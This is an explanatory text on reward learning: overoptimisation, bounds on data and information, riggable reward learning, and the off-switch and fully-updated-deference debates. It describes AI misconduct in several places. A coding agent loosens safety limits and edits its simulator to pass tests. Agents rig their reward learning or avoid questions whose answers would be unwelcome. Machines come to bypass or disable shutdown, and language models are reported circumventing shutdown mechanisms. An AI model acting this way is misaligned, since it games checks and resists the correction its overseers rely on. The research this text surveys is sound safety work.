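Optimising an unfinished estimate can also leave people worse off than a weaker search would have. For example, the planner with the estimate Û = d − n gives night runs half their true weight. As it raises daytime deliveries from 600 parcels to 1,000, both Û and U* rise from 6 to 10. Once it can't add more daytime deliveries, each night run delivers another 150 parcels, which raises Û by 0.5 but lowers U* by 0.5. After ten night runs, Û is 15 and U* is 5. When the learned score keeps rising while the true score falls, researchers call it overoptimisation.

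Gao and colleagues measured the pattern in language models in 2022. Tracing the curve with human judges would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its score as the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They used most of these labels to train smaller proxy reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and then optimised against the proxies while tracking the gold score.

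They used two methods of optimisation. One was best-of-n sampling, which keeps only the top-scoring of n drafts and moves the policy log n − (n − 1)/n nats from its starting point. The other method was reinforcement learning with PPO. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d),

where α and β are constants fitted to the data. Gold scores rose roughly in line with d at first, then levelled off and fell.

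These formulas imply how far a developer can optimise past the peak before losing the whole gain. Under best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting value at d = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. Under reinforcement learning the factor is e², about 7.4, if the formula holds that far out. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data with n up to 1,000 and then checked it with n up to 60,000, so its fit above 1,000 was a prediction.

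Larger proxies had a smaller β and so held up better under optimisation. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did hardly better than chance. Somewhat surprisingly, a larger policy did no more damage. The gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same for both. Because only two policy sizes were tested, this is weak evidence about much stronger optimisers.

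Regressional Goodhart alone can't produce a fall in true value, because in that model true value always rises with the estimate. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to responses unlike those the proxy learned from. If longer answers were better throughout the training data, for example, the proxy may go on rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, suggest why optimisers find such errors readily. A reward model compresses many human criteria into one number, and surface features such as length, deference and tidy formatting survive the compression. Training favours these features because they are also easier to produce than sound reasoning. On this account, the proxy's errors are far from independent of true value. Kwa and colleagues likewise think dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw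 a fall even though open reward models look light-tailed, but they allow that OpenAI's models may instead have had heavier tails.

Overoptimisation can occur without a separate reward model. Some newer methods train the policy directly on the comparisons, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits them, with GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score. The formula's error was half that of a quadratic curve in KL divergence. Correcting the training objective for length did not reduce the overoptimisation and may have made it worse, so length can't be the only feature involved.

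The experiment with the gold model measured only the gap between two reward models. Gao and colleagues note that overoptimisation also comes from the gap between people's labels and what people actually want, which their set-up leaves out. The gold and proxy models were also from the same family and may have shared some errors, so optimising could have done more harm than the curves indicate.

### What more comparisons buy

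Gao and colleagues varied the amount of data but found no clean formula for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simple model. There is a large stock of possible responses, whose true values are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each response suits a given prompt with probability p. The learner sees M comparisons, and its policy may move K nats from a starting policy that chooses without regard to value. The average gain in true value is then at most

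σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The proof treats the two quantities in the brackets separately. The argument for K uses the fact that the starting policy's choices are unrelated to value, so the value of its choice is no more spread out than a single normal draw. A standard inequality then shows that moving K nats away from that policy can raise the average value by at most K/t + tσ²/2, for any positive t. Setting t = √(2K)/σ gives the tightest limit, σ√(2K).

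The proof limits how much the data can help by counting responses. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and on average at most 2pM of those suit the prompt. The data give no information about any other response, so the expected value of choosing one is only average. At most, the policy can find the highest of about 2pM normal draws. This is the problem of the 100 timetables without the errors, and the highest of N draws averages at most σ√(2 log N). For N = 100 this bound is 3.03σ, while the exact average is 2.51σ.

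Aouad and colleagues also show that a learner can come close to the bound. The learner compares every pair within a set of about √(2M) responses and picks the highest-ranked one that suits the prompt, within its divergence budget. For large budgets and data sets, its gain is at least about 1/√2 of the bound. The same holds if people err at the Bradley–Terry rate.

Since the bound contains the square root of a logarithm, more data soon raises it very little. With p = 0.001, 300,000 comparisons limit the gain to about 3.6σ, and 3 million raise the limit to about 4.2σ. Doubling the 3.6σ limit would take some 65 trillion comparisons. More data also justifies only slightly more optimisation. With the same tenfold increase in data, the value of K at which the two limits meet rises from 6.4 to 8.7 nats, or from best-of-1,600 to best-of-16,000. When pM is large, a tenfold increase adds about 2.3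 nats whatever p is. A developer who has found a good stopping point for one data set could therefore adjust it for a larger one without knowing p, which nobody does.

To test the formula, the researchers repeated the gold-model experiment on a larger scale. A reward model with 70 billion parameters labelled the data, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The researchers trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, with 300 for each prompt. A language model then wrote 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. The researchers ranked these responses with each proxy and recorded the highest average gold score across all amounts of optimisation.

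They then fitted curves of the form a + b·f(M) to these peaks. R² is the share of variation that a curve accounts for.

| Proxy and labels (best-of-n) | √log M | log M | √M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters, exact labels | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 |
| 0.6 billion parameters, noisy labels | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 |
| 1.7 billion parameters, noisy labels | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 |

The experiment clearly rules out growth in proportion to √M or M, but it distinguishes √log M from log M less well. The two fit about equally for the smallest proxy, and log M fits slightly better with noisy labels. With exact labels, √log M fits the larger proxies better by a statistically significant margin. The paper's abstract reports fits of 97 to 99 per cent, but this holds only for exact labels. With noise that reversed about a third of the labels, R² was between 0.947 and 0.963.

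The fit supports the shape of the curve more than the explanation for it. In the model, comparisons give no information about responses outside the data, but every response in the evaluation was outside the data. The proxies did well because they generalised, and p only roughly represents how well they generalised. The gold scores weren't normally distributed either. The researchers found each peak by looking at the gold score, which a developer who has only Û can't do. The researchers list human preferences and actual policy training among the tests still to be done.

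### How much information a safe objective needs

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider an agent that knows exactly how its environment works and picks the policy that maximises a fixed Û. Û scores only outcomes, not how the agent brings them about. They ask how many bits of information about U* a designer must put into Û for the result to be safe.

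They define safety by two reference points. One is the value of a policy chosen in complete ignorance. A robot controlled by an untrained neural network falls over, which is useless but harmless. The other is the value of perfectly optimising an arbitrary objective unrelated to U*. A superintelligent robot doing that might rearrange the world into something nobody wants. The authors assume that this second value is close to zero and far below the first, and they call a result catastrophic if it falls below a threshold v somewhere between the two. Their main theorem states that an agent stays at or above the threshold only if

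I(U*; Û) ≥ (1/a) · KL(v ‖ q).

I(U*; Û) is the mutual information, the number of bits that Û contains about U*, and the designer has to supply at least that many. The quantity a is the highest probability with which a capable agent can bring about any single outcome. KL(v ‖ q) is the divergence between coins that land heads with probabilities v and q, where q is the value of optimising an arbitrary objective plus half its standard deviation.

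A toy case illustrates the theorem. Each outcome has a true value of 1 if it is safe and 0 if it is unsafe. The outcomes are divided at random into L groups, only one of which will turn out to be attainable. The designer doesn't know which, so Û must rank a safe outcome highest in nearly every group. Suppose one outcome in a thousand is safe and the agent must end up with a safe one 90 per cent of the time. The designer must then supply about 8.5 bits of information per group, or at least 8.5 million bits for a million groups. An answer to a comparison carries at most one bit, so the designer needs at least 8.5 million comparisons, and more if people make errors. Yet an agent that acted at random in the same world could be safe 95 per cent of the time, because the toy case allows most policies to lead to safe outcomes even though most outcomes are unsafe.

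The theorem assumes that the true values of different outcomes are independent, so that knowing the value of one reveals nothing about any other. Human values aren't independent in this way. In the delivery town, a learner that knew U* had the form d − wn could rank a billion timetables after learning one number, w, and learning w to one part in a thousand takes about 10 bits. The learner would have to know the form already, and nobody knows it for human values in general. But even partial knowledge of the form would make the real requirement much smaller than the theorem's.

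Marklund and colleagues recognise the problem and prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into known groups, with values equal within a group and independent between groups. Here *a* becomes the largest chance that the agent can reach a given group. They concede that these assumptions are unlikely ever to hold exactly. They argue that the requirement would still be enormous, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable under the same conditions, so a whole group may be as hard to reach as a single member.

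The second version depends mostly on that argument, which can easily fail. Suppose a group contains a million outcomes, each with a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. If they are all attainable together or not at all, the designer still needs 8.5 million bits. If their chances are independent, the agent can reach at least one of them 63 per cent of the time, and the requirement drops to about 13 bits. Some broad groups are also almost always attainable. For example, a delivery planner can nearly always run a quiet daytime timetable. When such a group exists, the theorem no longer implies that a safe Û needs much information.

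The theorem shows that a safe learned objective must rank a safe outcome first in every situation its optimiser might face, but not that learning one takes an impractical amount of data. The paper's example is a coding agent that runs an electricity grid and scores well if there are few outages and its code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them and alters the simulator so that its code still passes. A designer could rule out both changes after seeing them, but would have to anticipate whatever the agent tried next.

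The paper's other main result concerns a limited optimiser. The agent now maximises

λ · E[Û] − KL(P ‖ P₀),

where P is its distribution over policies, P₀ spreads its choice evenly over the best policies available to an ignorant agent, and λ sets the strength of the optimisation. However few bits the designer can supply, some Û and some positive λ let the agent do better than ignorance, provided the policies in P₀ sometimes differ in true value. The authors call this Goldilocks' law. A weak hint about which harmless policies are better is worth following a little way. But the theorem only proves that a suitable Û and λ exist. It gives no method of finding λ for the Û that a developer actually has.

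### Limiting the optimisation

The simplest way to limit optimisation is to stop early. In the gold-model experiments, the researchers could see where the gold score peaked, so stopping there would have captured the whole available gain. A developer has to estimate the peak, for instance by paying people to judge samples during training. That works if people can recognise the decline and the samples are harmless enough to produce. A language model's drafts usually are, because nobody has to act on them, but a month of night deliveries would not be harmless enough to run as a test.

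Developers of language models more often add a KL penalty. Gao and colleagues found that, once the policy had moved a given distance, the penalty gave a higher proxy score but did not measurably improve the gold score, so its effect was like that of stopping early. They warn that this finding may be sensitive to training settings. PPO itself also limits how far each update moves the policy, and this limit seemed to cause less overoptimisation than the explicit penalty did, for reasons they could not explain.

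KL divergence is also an unreliable measure of how much a policy has been optimised. Reinforcement learning needed a far larger divergence than best-of-n sampling to get the same result, so a limit that is safe for one method may be needlessly strict or dangerous for the other. A policy can move a long way in directions that affect neither score, or change its behaviour substantially with a small, well-aimed shift, and heavy-tailed errors are the extreme case of the latter. Kwa and colleagues mention a proposal by Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan to penalise changes in the situations a policy reaches instead of its actions, but they show that KL divergence has the same weakness when it is measured over situations.

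Capping the learned score removes its heavy tails. Developers of game-playing systems have long clipped rewards to between −1 and 1. But a cap does harm when the real stakes are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues point out that a stock-trading system with capped rewards has no reason to avoid a ruinous loss more than a large one.

Unlike these methods, which restrain the optimiser without improving Û, an ensemble is meant to improve Û. Developers train several reward models and average their scores, so that independent errors partly cancel. With three models for the 100 timetables, each with independent errors as large as before, the chosen timetable's true value would rise from 1.77 to 2.17. If half of each model's error variance were common to all three, it would rise only to 1.94, and even an unlimited number of such models would bring it to no more than 2.05. Reward models trained on the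 same answers will share many errors. Aouad and colleagues cite experimental findings consistent with this. Coste and colleagues (2024) found that ensembles help against overoptimisation, and Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) found that they reduce reward hacking without eliminating it.

Pessimism lowers the scores of plans whose value is uncertain, using disagreement within an ensemble or another measure of uncertainty. In the example with unequal errors, the top new design scored 7.1 with an error of standard deviation 3, and the top familiar timetable scored 2.5 with an error of 0.5. Subtracting one standard deviation gives 4.1 against 2.0, so the planner would still usually pick the new design. Subtracting three gives −1.9 against 1.0, which favours the familiar timetable. The choice therefore depends on the size of the deduction, which a developer has to set without seeing the true values.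 Aouad and colleagues describe a theoretical result by Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) in which a policy trained on the best-fitting reward function can fail while one trained on a pessimistic estimate succeeds, provided the data cover the relevant behaviour well enough.

Pessimism can't correct an error that the uncertainty estimate misses. If every model in the ensemble learned from residents who sleep through the night runs, they will all underrate the noise by about the same amount, so the planner will deduct almost nothing. Where the models disagree, a large deduction also rules out new designs that are better than anything the town has tried. Asking residents about those designs before any van leaves the depot might have shown that they were better.

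## Learning the goal while already acting on it

Asking residents about a new timetable takes time and money, so the delivery planner has to estimate what an answer is worth. Suppose it still assigns probability 0.7 to candidate B, which scores a plan as d, and 0.3 to candidate A, which scores it as d − 2n. It must choose between a day plan with (d, n) = (5, 0) and a night plan with (d, n) = (8, 4). The day plan scores 5 under either candidate. The night plan scores 8 under B and 0 under A, for an expected score of 5.6, so a planner that has to decide at once will send the vans out at night.

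If the planner can ask first and residents answer reliably, it will run the night plan when B is true and the day plan when A is true. The average value is then 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 5 = 7.1, which is 1.5 more than acting without asking. Decision theorists call this gain the value of information, and the planner should ask if asking itself loses less value than this. The gain shrinks as the planner becomes surer of B, to 0.5 at a probability of 0.9 and 0.05 at 0.99.

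A planner that keeps only its best guess, B, assigns no value to asking, because it treats B as certain and expects the answer to confirm B and leave its choice unchanged. Reward models that return a single fitted function have the same drawback, because the function doesn't indicate which questions are still worth asking.

Asking matters more when an action can't be undone. Suppose the decision covers ten weeks and the residents' answer takes a week to arrive. If the planner can change the timetable every week, it should run the night plan while it waits. The first week is worth 5.6 on average and each of the other nine 7.1, for a total of 69.5, against 68.9 if it starts with the day plan. But if night runs require a contract that binds the company for all ten weeks, signing at once is worth only 56, while a week of day runs followed by an informed choice is worth 68.9. The planner should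 now wait, although the night plan still has the higher expected value for the week ahead. It can reach this decision by averaging over its posterior, without an extra deduction for uncertainty, but it has to know that the contract is binding and that an answer is coming.

### Learning that the agent can influence

In these examples, the planner's choices affect when it learns about noise but not what it learns. A real planner would have more control and might choose which districts to survey. Residents far from the depot sleep through the night runs. If the planner scores its own plans using the function it learns from the survey, it has an incentive to survey those distant districts, because the better plan scores 8 under B and only 5 under A.

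Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, analysed agents that learn a reward function and maximise it at the same time. In their framework, a learning process is a rule that takes the complete history h of the agent's actions and observations and returns a probability for each reward function R. The agent picks the policy π that maximises

Σₕ P(h | π) · Σ_R P(R | h) · R(h).

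Its actions therefore count twice. They earn reward, and they help decide which function measures the reward.

A learning process is riggable if the agent's policy can change the average of the reward functions it expects to learn, and unriggable otherwise. A process is uninfluenceable if facts about the world, outside the agent's control, determine which reward function is right, so that the agent's observations only help it find out. This is a stronger condition, so every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable.

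Armstrong and his co-authors illustrate this with a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. Banking gives a reward of 10 and medicine a reward of 1. The same learning rule can fall into any of the three classes, depending on what the child believes about the parents.

| What the child believes | Type of learning |
|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | Uninfluenceable |
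| Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Riggable |

If the child knows how the parents disagree, it chooses a career by choosing which parent to ask. If the parents' answers are independent, the child can't predict which parent will recommend banking, so the choice of parent doesn't change the answer on average. But if the parents happen to disagree, nothing determines which career is right until the child asks.

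Even an unriggable process can go badly wrong. In another of the paper's examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or as black, and the agent earns a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can reverse the reward, so that it earns the same amount if its opponent wins. Either way, the chance that the agent will be rewarded for a white victory is one half, so the process is unriggable. The agent will still choose the reversal, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

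An agent with a riggable learning process may also choose a policy that is sure to do worse than another by every reward function it might learn. Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty. Suppose that asking the mother subtracts one point under both reward functions. The child who knows what each parent will say still asks her, because a banker's reward of 10 − 1 = 9 is higher than a doctor's reward of 1. Yet asking the father would have scored higher under both functions. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never sacrifices reward with certainty. If the process is riggable, its reward functions can be reassigned, without changing the structure of the learning, so that the best policy does. A riggable process that seems to behave well therefore does so because of its particular reward functions.

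The researchers also trained agents on a small grid version of the career choice. Money is one step north of the start and is worth 10 to a banker, while a stethoscope is one step south and is worth 1 to a doctor. The father is one square to the west and the mother two squares to the east. Each turn reduces the reward by 0.1. The standard agent adopts the answer of whichever parent it meets first, and if it meets neither, it scores itself by an equal mixture of the two rewards. The other, called the counterfactual agent, treats whatever the mother would say as correct.

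| What the agents know at the start | Standard agent, by its own measure | Standard agent, true score | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother will say "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| The answers are independent | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| The answers agree | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

Even when the standard agent knows that the mother will say "banker", it walks over to hear her, because only a recorded answer changes its reward function. When it knows that both parents will say "doctor", it avoids them and takes the money. It then scores 4.9 (half of 10, less 0.1) on its own mixed reward function, but −0.1 on the doctor reward function. When the answers are independent, it asks the father because he is nearer. He and the mother disagree half the time, and when they do, the agent collects the wrong object and scores −0.3.

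The experiment shows that ordinary reinforcement learning, here Q-learning, finds the behaviour the theory predicts, including the refusal to ask a question whose answer would be unwelcome. It doesn't show that the counterfactual agent is better at finding out what is right, because the "true" scores depend on stipulating that the mother is right.

The counterfactual agent's design works for any learning process. The designers pick a default policy and define the right reward function as the one the process would have taught if the agent had followed that policy. Armstrong and colleagues give the example of an agent told to maximise whatever reward function people will have written in an envelope an hour from now. That agent can write one itself. An agent told to maximise the reward function people would have written if nobody had switched it on gains nothing by writing in the envelope, because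 its own message is not evidence of what they would have written.

For the delivery planner, the equivalent would be to maximise the function that a survey of the whole town would have produced if the planner had stayed off. The planner would no longer gain anything by choosing which districts to survey. But residents in that imagined town have never lived with the new timetable, so anything they would learn from it doesn't count. The researchers also acknowledge that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while it runs, so the designers of an uninfluenceable one have to settle a great deal in advance. The designers would also have to define terms such as "asking" and "parent" precisely enough for a machine, a difficulty close to the one that led people to propose learning the goal.

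### Assistance games and the off switch

An assistance game avoids rigging by assuming that the reward function is fixed and known to the human, so the machine's actions can reveal it but not change it. Rohin Shah points out in a newsletter about Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible* that the human can also do better than act as if the machine weren't there, because she can choose actions that teach it.

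This protection depends on how accurate the machine's model of the human is. If the planner assumes that every district reports the same weight on noise, it expects to learn as much from one district as from another. It may then survey the distant ones because they are cheaper to reach, and learn the wrong function.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) used an assistance game in *The Off-Switch Game* to study when a machine would let people switch it off. The machine is considering an action but doesn't know the action's utility to the human, U. It can act at once, bypassing the human; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or announce the action and wait for the human to let it go ahead or switch it off.

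In the delivery town, the action is to replace the day plan with the night plan, and switching the planner off leaves the day plan in place. Relative to the day plan, U is +3 if B is true and −5 if A is true. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 5 = 0.6. If the planner waits and the human always chooses correctly, the change goes ahead only when it helps, which is worth 0.7 × 3 = 2.1. The planner's incentive to wait is the difference, 1.5, which equals the value of asking because the human's choice of whether to switch the planner off gives it the same information as an answer.

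The general formula for the incentive is

Δ = E[π(U) · U] − max{E[U], 0},

where π(U) is the probability that the human lets the action proceed. Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors proved that Δ is never negative if the human is perfectly rational, and that it is positive whenever the machine thinks U could be either above or below zero. The human's responsiveness to U is essential to this result. A switch that goes off at random, as if struck by lightning, never gives the machine a reason to prefer waiting.

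Human error weakens the incentive to wait. If the human errs at the Bradley–Terry rate, she allows the night plan 95 per cent of the time when B is true and less than 1 per cent of the time when A is true. When the probability of B is 0.7, the incentive falls only from 1.5 to 1.39. At 0.99 it is −0.09, so the planner does better by its own estimate if it bypasses her. The incentive changes sign at a probability of about 0.97. Above that, the planner would still rate the night plan as better after an order to stop, because it would attribute the order to error.

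If the machine's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the researchers' formula becomes

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · Pr(C).

Here π′(U) is the rate at which the human's willingness to allow the action rises with its utility, and C is the event that she overrules the machine's best guess. The first term grows with the machine's uncertainty about U and with how closely her decisions track U. The second is what the machine would expect to lose if she overruled it equally often but at random. A machine that is certain about U will defer only to a perfectly rational human. The researchers think this is sometimes right, and their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child a large red off switch.

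A designer can't fix the problem by making the machine as uncertain as possible. In simulations with customers whose preferences varied, the machine produced the most value when its uncertainty matched what the evidence justified. Extra uncertainty gave the machine a stronger incentive to wait but made it less useful, and the loss was larger when it had more actions to choose from.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Wängberg and colleagues, recasts the game as one of incomplete information in which Nature first draws the action's utility. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, object that this version models an irrational human as someone who minimises her own utility, and that its machine never learns from her. In their own version, the human sends the machine messages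 about her preferences, and the machine fits a model of her utility to them. They prove that when her rationality is limited, the machine remains under her supervision only if it represents its uncertainty about her utility, which a standard neural network that outputs a single prediction doesn't do.

They also found that the data can undermine deference. Annotators usually have to pick one of two answers, even when they consider the two incomparable. They may then pick differently on another day, and the machine models them as error-prone. Since a machine has less reason to defer to people who make mistakes, a survey without a "can't compare" option could make the delivery planner less likely to let people stop it.

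### When the uncertainty runs out

In the off-switch game, the machine can learn only from the human's decision, and the game ends once she has made it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that if the machine could learn in other ways, it might disable the switch, gather the information, and then decide for itself. Shah finds this less alarming than it sounds, because a machine that knows doing nothing is safe might disable the switch and then only watch people until it understood what they wanted. He thinks the really bad outcomes come from a machine that grows confident in the wrong reward function.

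Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made a more general argument in *Problem of fully updated deference*. He imagines an AI that considers three utility functions possible and believes that people know which is right and will pursue it fairly well. No single outcome does well under all three. The AI therefore has a reason to let people press its shutdown button. Acting alone, it could only pursue an average of the three functions, while people would pursue the right one and achieve more of what it values, even if they are less skilled at optimising.

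But the AI could instead stay on, learn from people's behaviour which utility function is right, and then pursue that function better than they could. By its own assumptions, this is better than being shut down. An AI that foresees this has a reason to keep people away from the shutdown button before it has learned anything.

Yudkowsky considers two repairs. The first is to make the AI believe that human behaviour reveals nothing about which utility function is right. This contradicts the AI's reason for deferring, which was that people act on the right function, because their behaviour would then reveal it. The second is to give the AI uncertainty that no evidence could resolve. The AI would then learn what it could, average over the remaining possibilities, and treat the average as a fixed utility function.

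Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), which explains the dispute to general readers, describes a hypothetical AI that intends to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. The AI doesn't know the colour and may be eager to learn it. But all its candidate utility functions favour filling the universe with paperclips, so learning about colours will never make it reconsider that plan.

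The delivery planner can become nearly certain very quickly. If it surveys only the distant districts, residents there choose (6, 1) over (5, 0) about 73 per cent of the time. Once the noisy plan is three choices ahead, which takes six or seven answers on average, the probability of B is about 98 per cent. At that point the planner prefers to bypass the human, so even if the true function is A, it will act on B without asking the residents near the depot.

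Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, makes the same criticism with formal examples. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the original name for assistance games.) In his scenarios, programmers make errors in specifying which reward functions the machine considers, and these errors remove its incentive to obey a shutdown command. People need an off switch most when something else has gone wrong, and an incentive that depends on a correct prior may fail at the same time. Carey would prefer a guarantee that depends on fewer assumptions, such as the correctness of one small, verified module, though he describes difficulties with the simple ways of achieving such a guarantee.

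Shah replies that both criticisms apply only if the machine's beliefs are wrong. If its beliefs are right, a machine that has learned everything it can already knows that people don't want to die, and optimising what it has learned should lead to good results. In his view, the critics have to make the strong claim that designers can't write down even a reasonable prior over reward functions. Yudkowsky agrees that knowing how to specify a prior that reliably ended at the right function would solve most of the problem, but he doesn't think anyone knows how.

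According to Shah, Russell's answer is that the machine should never give any hypothesis a probability of zero. It could start with a simple set of reward functions and extend the set whenever the existing ones explain people's behaviour badly. Shah thinks this could work in principle but doubts it is computationally feasible, and he asks how it would cope with changing preferences. He also notes that both the prior and the model linking behaviour to preferences may be wrong. A richer set of reward functions doesn't correct an error in that model. In the survey of distant districts, the planner's list included the true function from the start.

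Ivan Vendrov, in *Updated Deference Is Not a Strong Argument*, defends the use of uncertainty on narrower grounds. He observes that Yudkowsky's text contains many heuristic arguments but only one worked example, in which the AI chooses among three utility functions, none of which is people's true one. The example therefore assumes the misspecification that makes the AI's final confidence dangerous. Vendrov doesn't claim this vindicates the approach, which he says may have other difficulties that nobody can resolve.

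The two sides disagree because they want different things from uncertainty. Paul Christiano, in a comment on Vendrov's post, says that uncertainty alone doesn't keep a machine correctable once it has seen all the evidence, so designers still need a learning procedure that gives the right answer in the limit of infinite data. Many researchers expect that to be very hard, and had hoped that a machine's willingness to accept correction would spare them the task. Yudkowsky's argument defeats that hope, but it doesn't show that uncertainty is useless in the meantime. A planner at 0.7 has good reason to wait for an answer, and waiting will correct it if its model of residents is sound. A planner that has converged on the wrong function no longer has that reason to wait.

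*Human Control* (2023) contains a theorem that makes the conditions explicit. It guarantees that a machine in an assistance game will be off whenever a vigilant human would have requested shutdown, provided that four things hold:

- the machine can work out from its observations what only the human knew at the start;
- it can control whether it shuts down;
- the human never requests shutdown when it isn't needed;
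- the machine knows everything else that the human has observed.

The theorem shows that these conditions are sufficient for the machine not to resist the switch, but it doesn't show that they are necessary. The condition on what the machine can work out amounts to requiring that it has already finished learning correctly, so the theorem is of little use to someone who wants the switch as a safeguard in case learning goes wrong.

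Benavoli and colleagues propose a safeguard that depends less on uncertainty. They would give the shutdown instruction lexical priority, so that no gain on the task could justify disobeying it. An ordinary utility function can't express this, because a large enough gain will always outweigh any finite penalty. The priority applies only after someone has given the instruction, so the machine doesn't gain by bringing about its own shutdown. The researchers admit that such a preference is hard to learn from data, so designers would probably have to write it in by hand.

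Telling a system to allow shutdown doesn't ensure that this instruction takes priority over finishing its task. Benavoli and colleagues cite experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which language models, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes circumvented a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Most resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which is supposed to take precedence over other instructions. These models don't maintain explicit probabilities over utility functions, so the experiments don't test the off-switch theorem.

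### Learning over many rounds

The off-switch game has one round, but a deployed assistant works with people repeatedly. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) present what they describe as the first efficient learning algorithms with guarantees for this repeated setting. In each of T rounds, the human has a preference that the assistant can't see. She takes an action, the assistant sees it and responds, and both receive the same reward, between 0 and 1. Her action both earns reward directly and signals what she wants.

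The researchers measure success by regret, the amount by which the total reward the human and assistant earn falls short of a benchmark. The benchmark is 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the total that the best fixed pair of policies would have earned in hindsight. Each pair has one policy for how the human acts on each preference and one for how the assistant responds to each action. The researchers don't use the full total as the benchmark because searching directly for the best pair is impractical. Ten possible preferences and five actions on each side already give about 30 billion pairs. They prove that no efficient algorithm can do better than 1 − 1/e in general, unless a standard conjecture in complexity theory is false.

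Against this lower benchmark, the regret grows no faster than about T^(3/4). The average shortfall per round therefore shrinks towards zero, but slowly, and a guarantee ten times as tight takes about 10,000 times as many rounds. If the human and the assistant start with a shared code that links sequences of her actions to policies for the assistant, the regret grows only about as fast as the square root of T, and the same improvement takes about 100 times as many rounds. In both cases the human's algorithm changes her policy only rarely, to give the assistant's algorithm time to adapt after each change.

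The guarantees make the strong assumption that the human follows a learning algorithm of her own. They also assume that the assistant sees the actual reward after every round. A system that is learning people's values has no such signal, since nobody can observe U* directly. The results also don't cover irreversible harm, because a disastrous round loses at most one point out of T and has no effect on the next round.

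Preferences may vary from round to round, but the model requires the whole sequence to be fixed before play begins, so preferences can't respond to anything the assistant does. The guarantees therefore don't cover an assistant whose suggestions change what people want. Ananthakrishnan and her co-authors prove that there are fundamental limits to learning optimal assistance when preferences aren't fixed in advance.

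### Asking better questions

If each answer costs something, the planner should also choose its questions well. Many methods pick the question with the highest expected information gain,

I(w; q) = H(w) − E[H(w | q)],

where w stands for the unknown weights in the utility function, q for the answer, and H for entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. With B at 0.7, the planner starts with 0.88 bits of uncertainty. A comparison between two daytime plans removes none of it. Asking residents to choose between (5, 0) and (6, 1) removes 0.14 bits on average, and asking them to choose between (5, 0) and (8, 4) removes 0.71. The last question is better because its options differ by several points under either candidate, so residents seldom err.

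Information gain differs from the value of information, which measures how much an answer improves a decision. The night plan (8, 4) beats the day plan only if the weight on each night run is below 0.75. If the planner already knew that the weight was either 2 or 20, asking which could provide a full bit of information, but the planner would choose the day plan either way. A planner with a particular decision to make should judge questions by their value for that decision. A general-purpose learner can't foresee all the decisions it will face, so it has more reason to use information gain.

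A robot often starts with a few human demonstrations of a task, then refines its estimate of the goal by asking for comparisons. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) addresses a weakness in this approach, which is that a person demonstrating a task can't attend to everything. Someone teaching a robot to carry coffee may keep it away from the laptop but forget to keep it away from people. The robot may then conclude, with some confidence, that distance from people hardly matters, and have to use its first questions to correct that mistake.

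Merker and her co-authors first sort the task's features into those the demonstrations taught well, those they left underspecified, and those that are irrelevant. They keep the learned weights for the well-taught features, discard the robot's beliefs about the underspecified ones, and push the weights of the irrelevant ones towards zero. The remaining uncertainty is then mostly about the underspecified features, so choosing questions by information gain targets them. The robot also tells the person which features to attend to when answering.

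In simulations of a robot arm carrying a kitchen utensil or a cup of coffee, the corrected starting point outperformed the standard one by up to 30.8 per cent when the robot could ask only a few questions. In a study with real users, the corrected starting point and the explanations each significantly improved the learned reward function, and using both worked better than using either alone.

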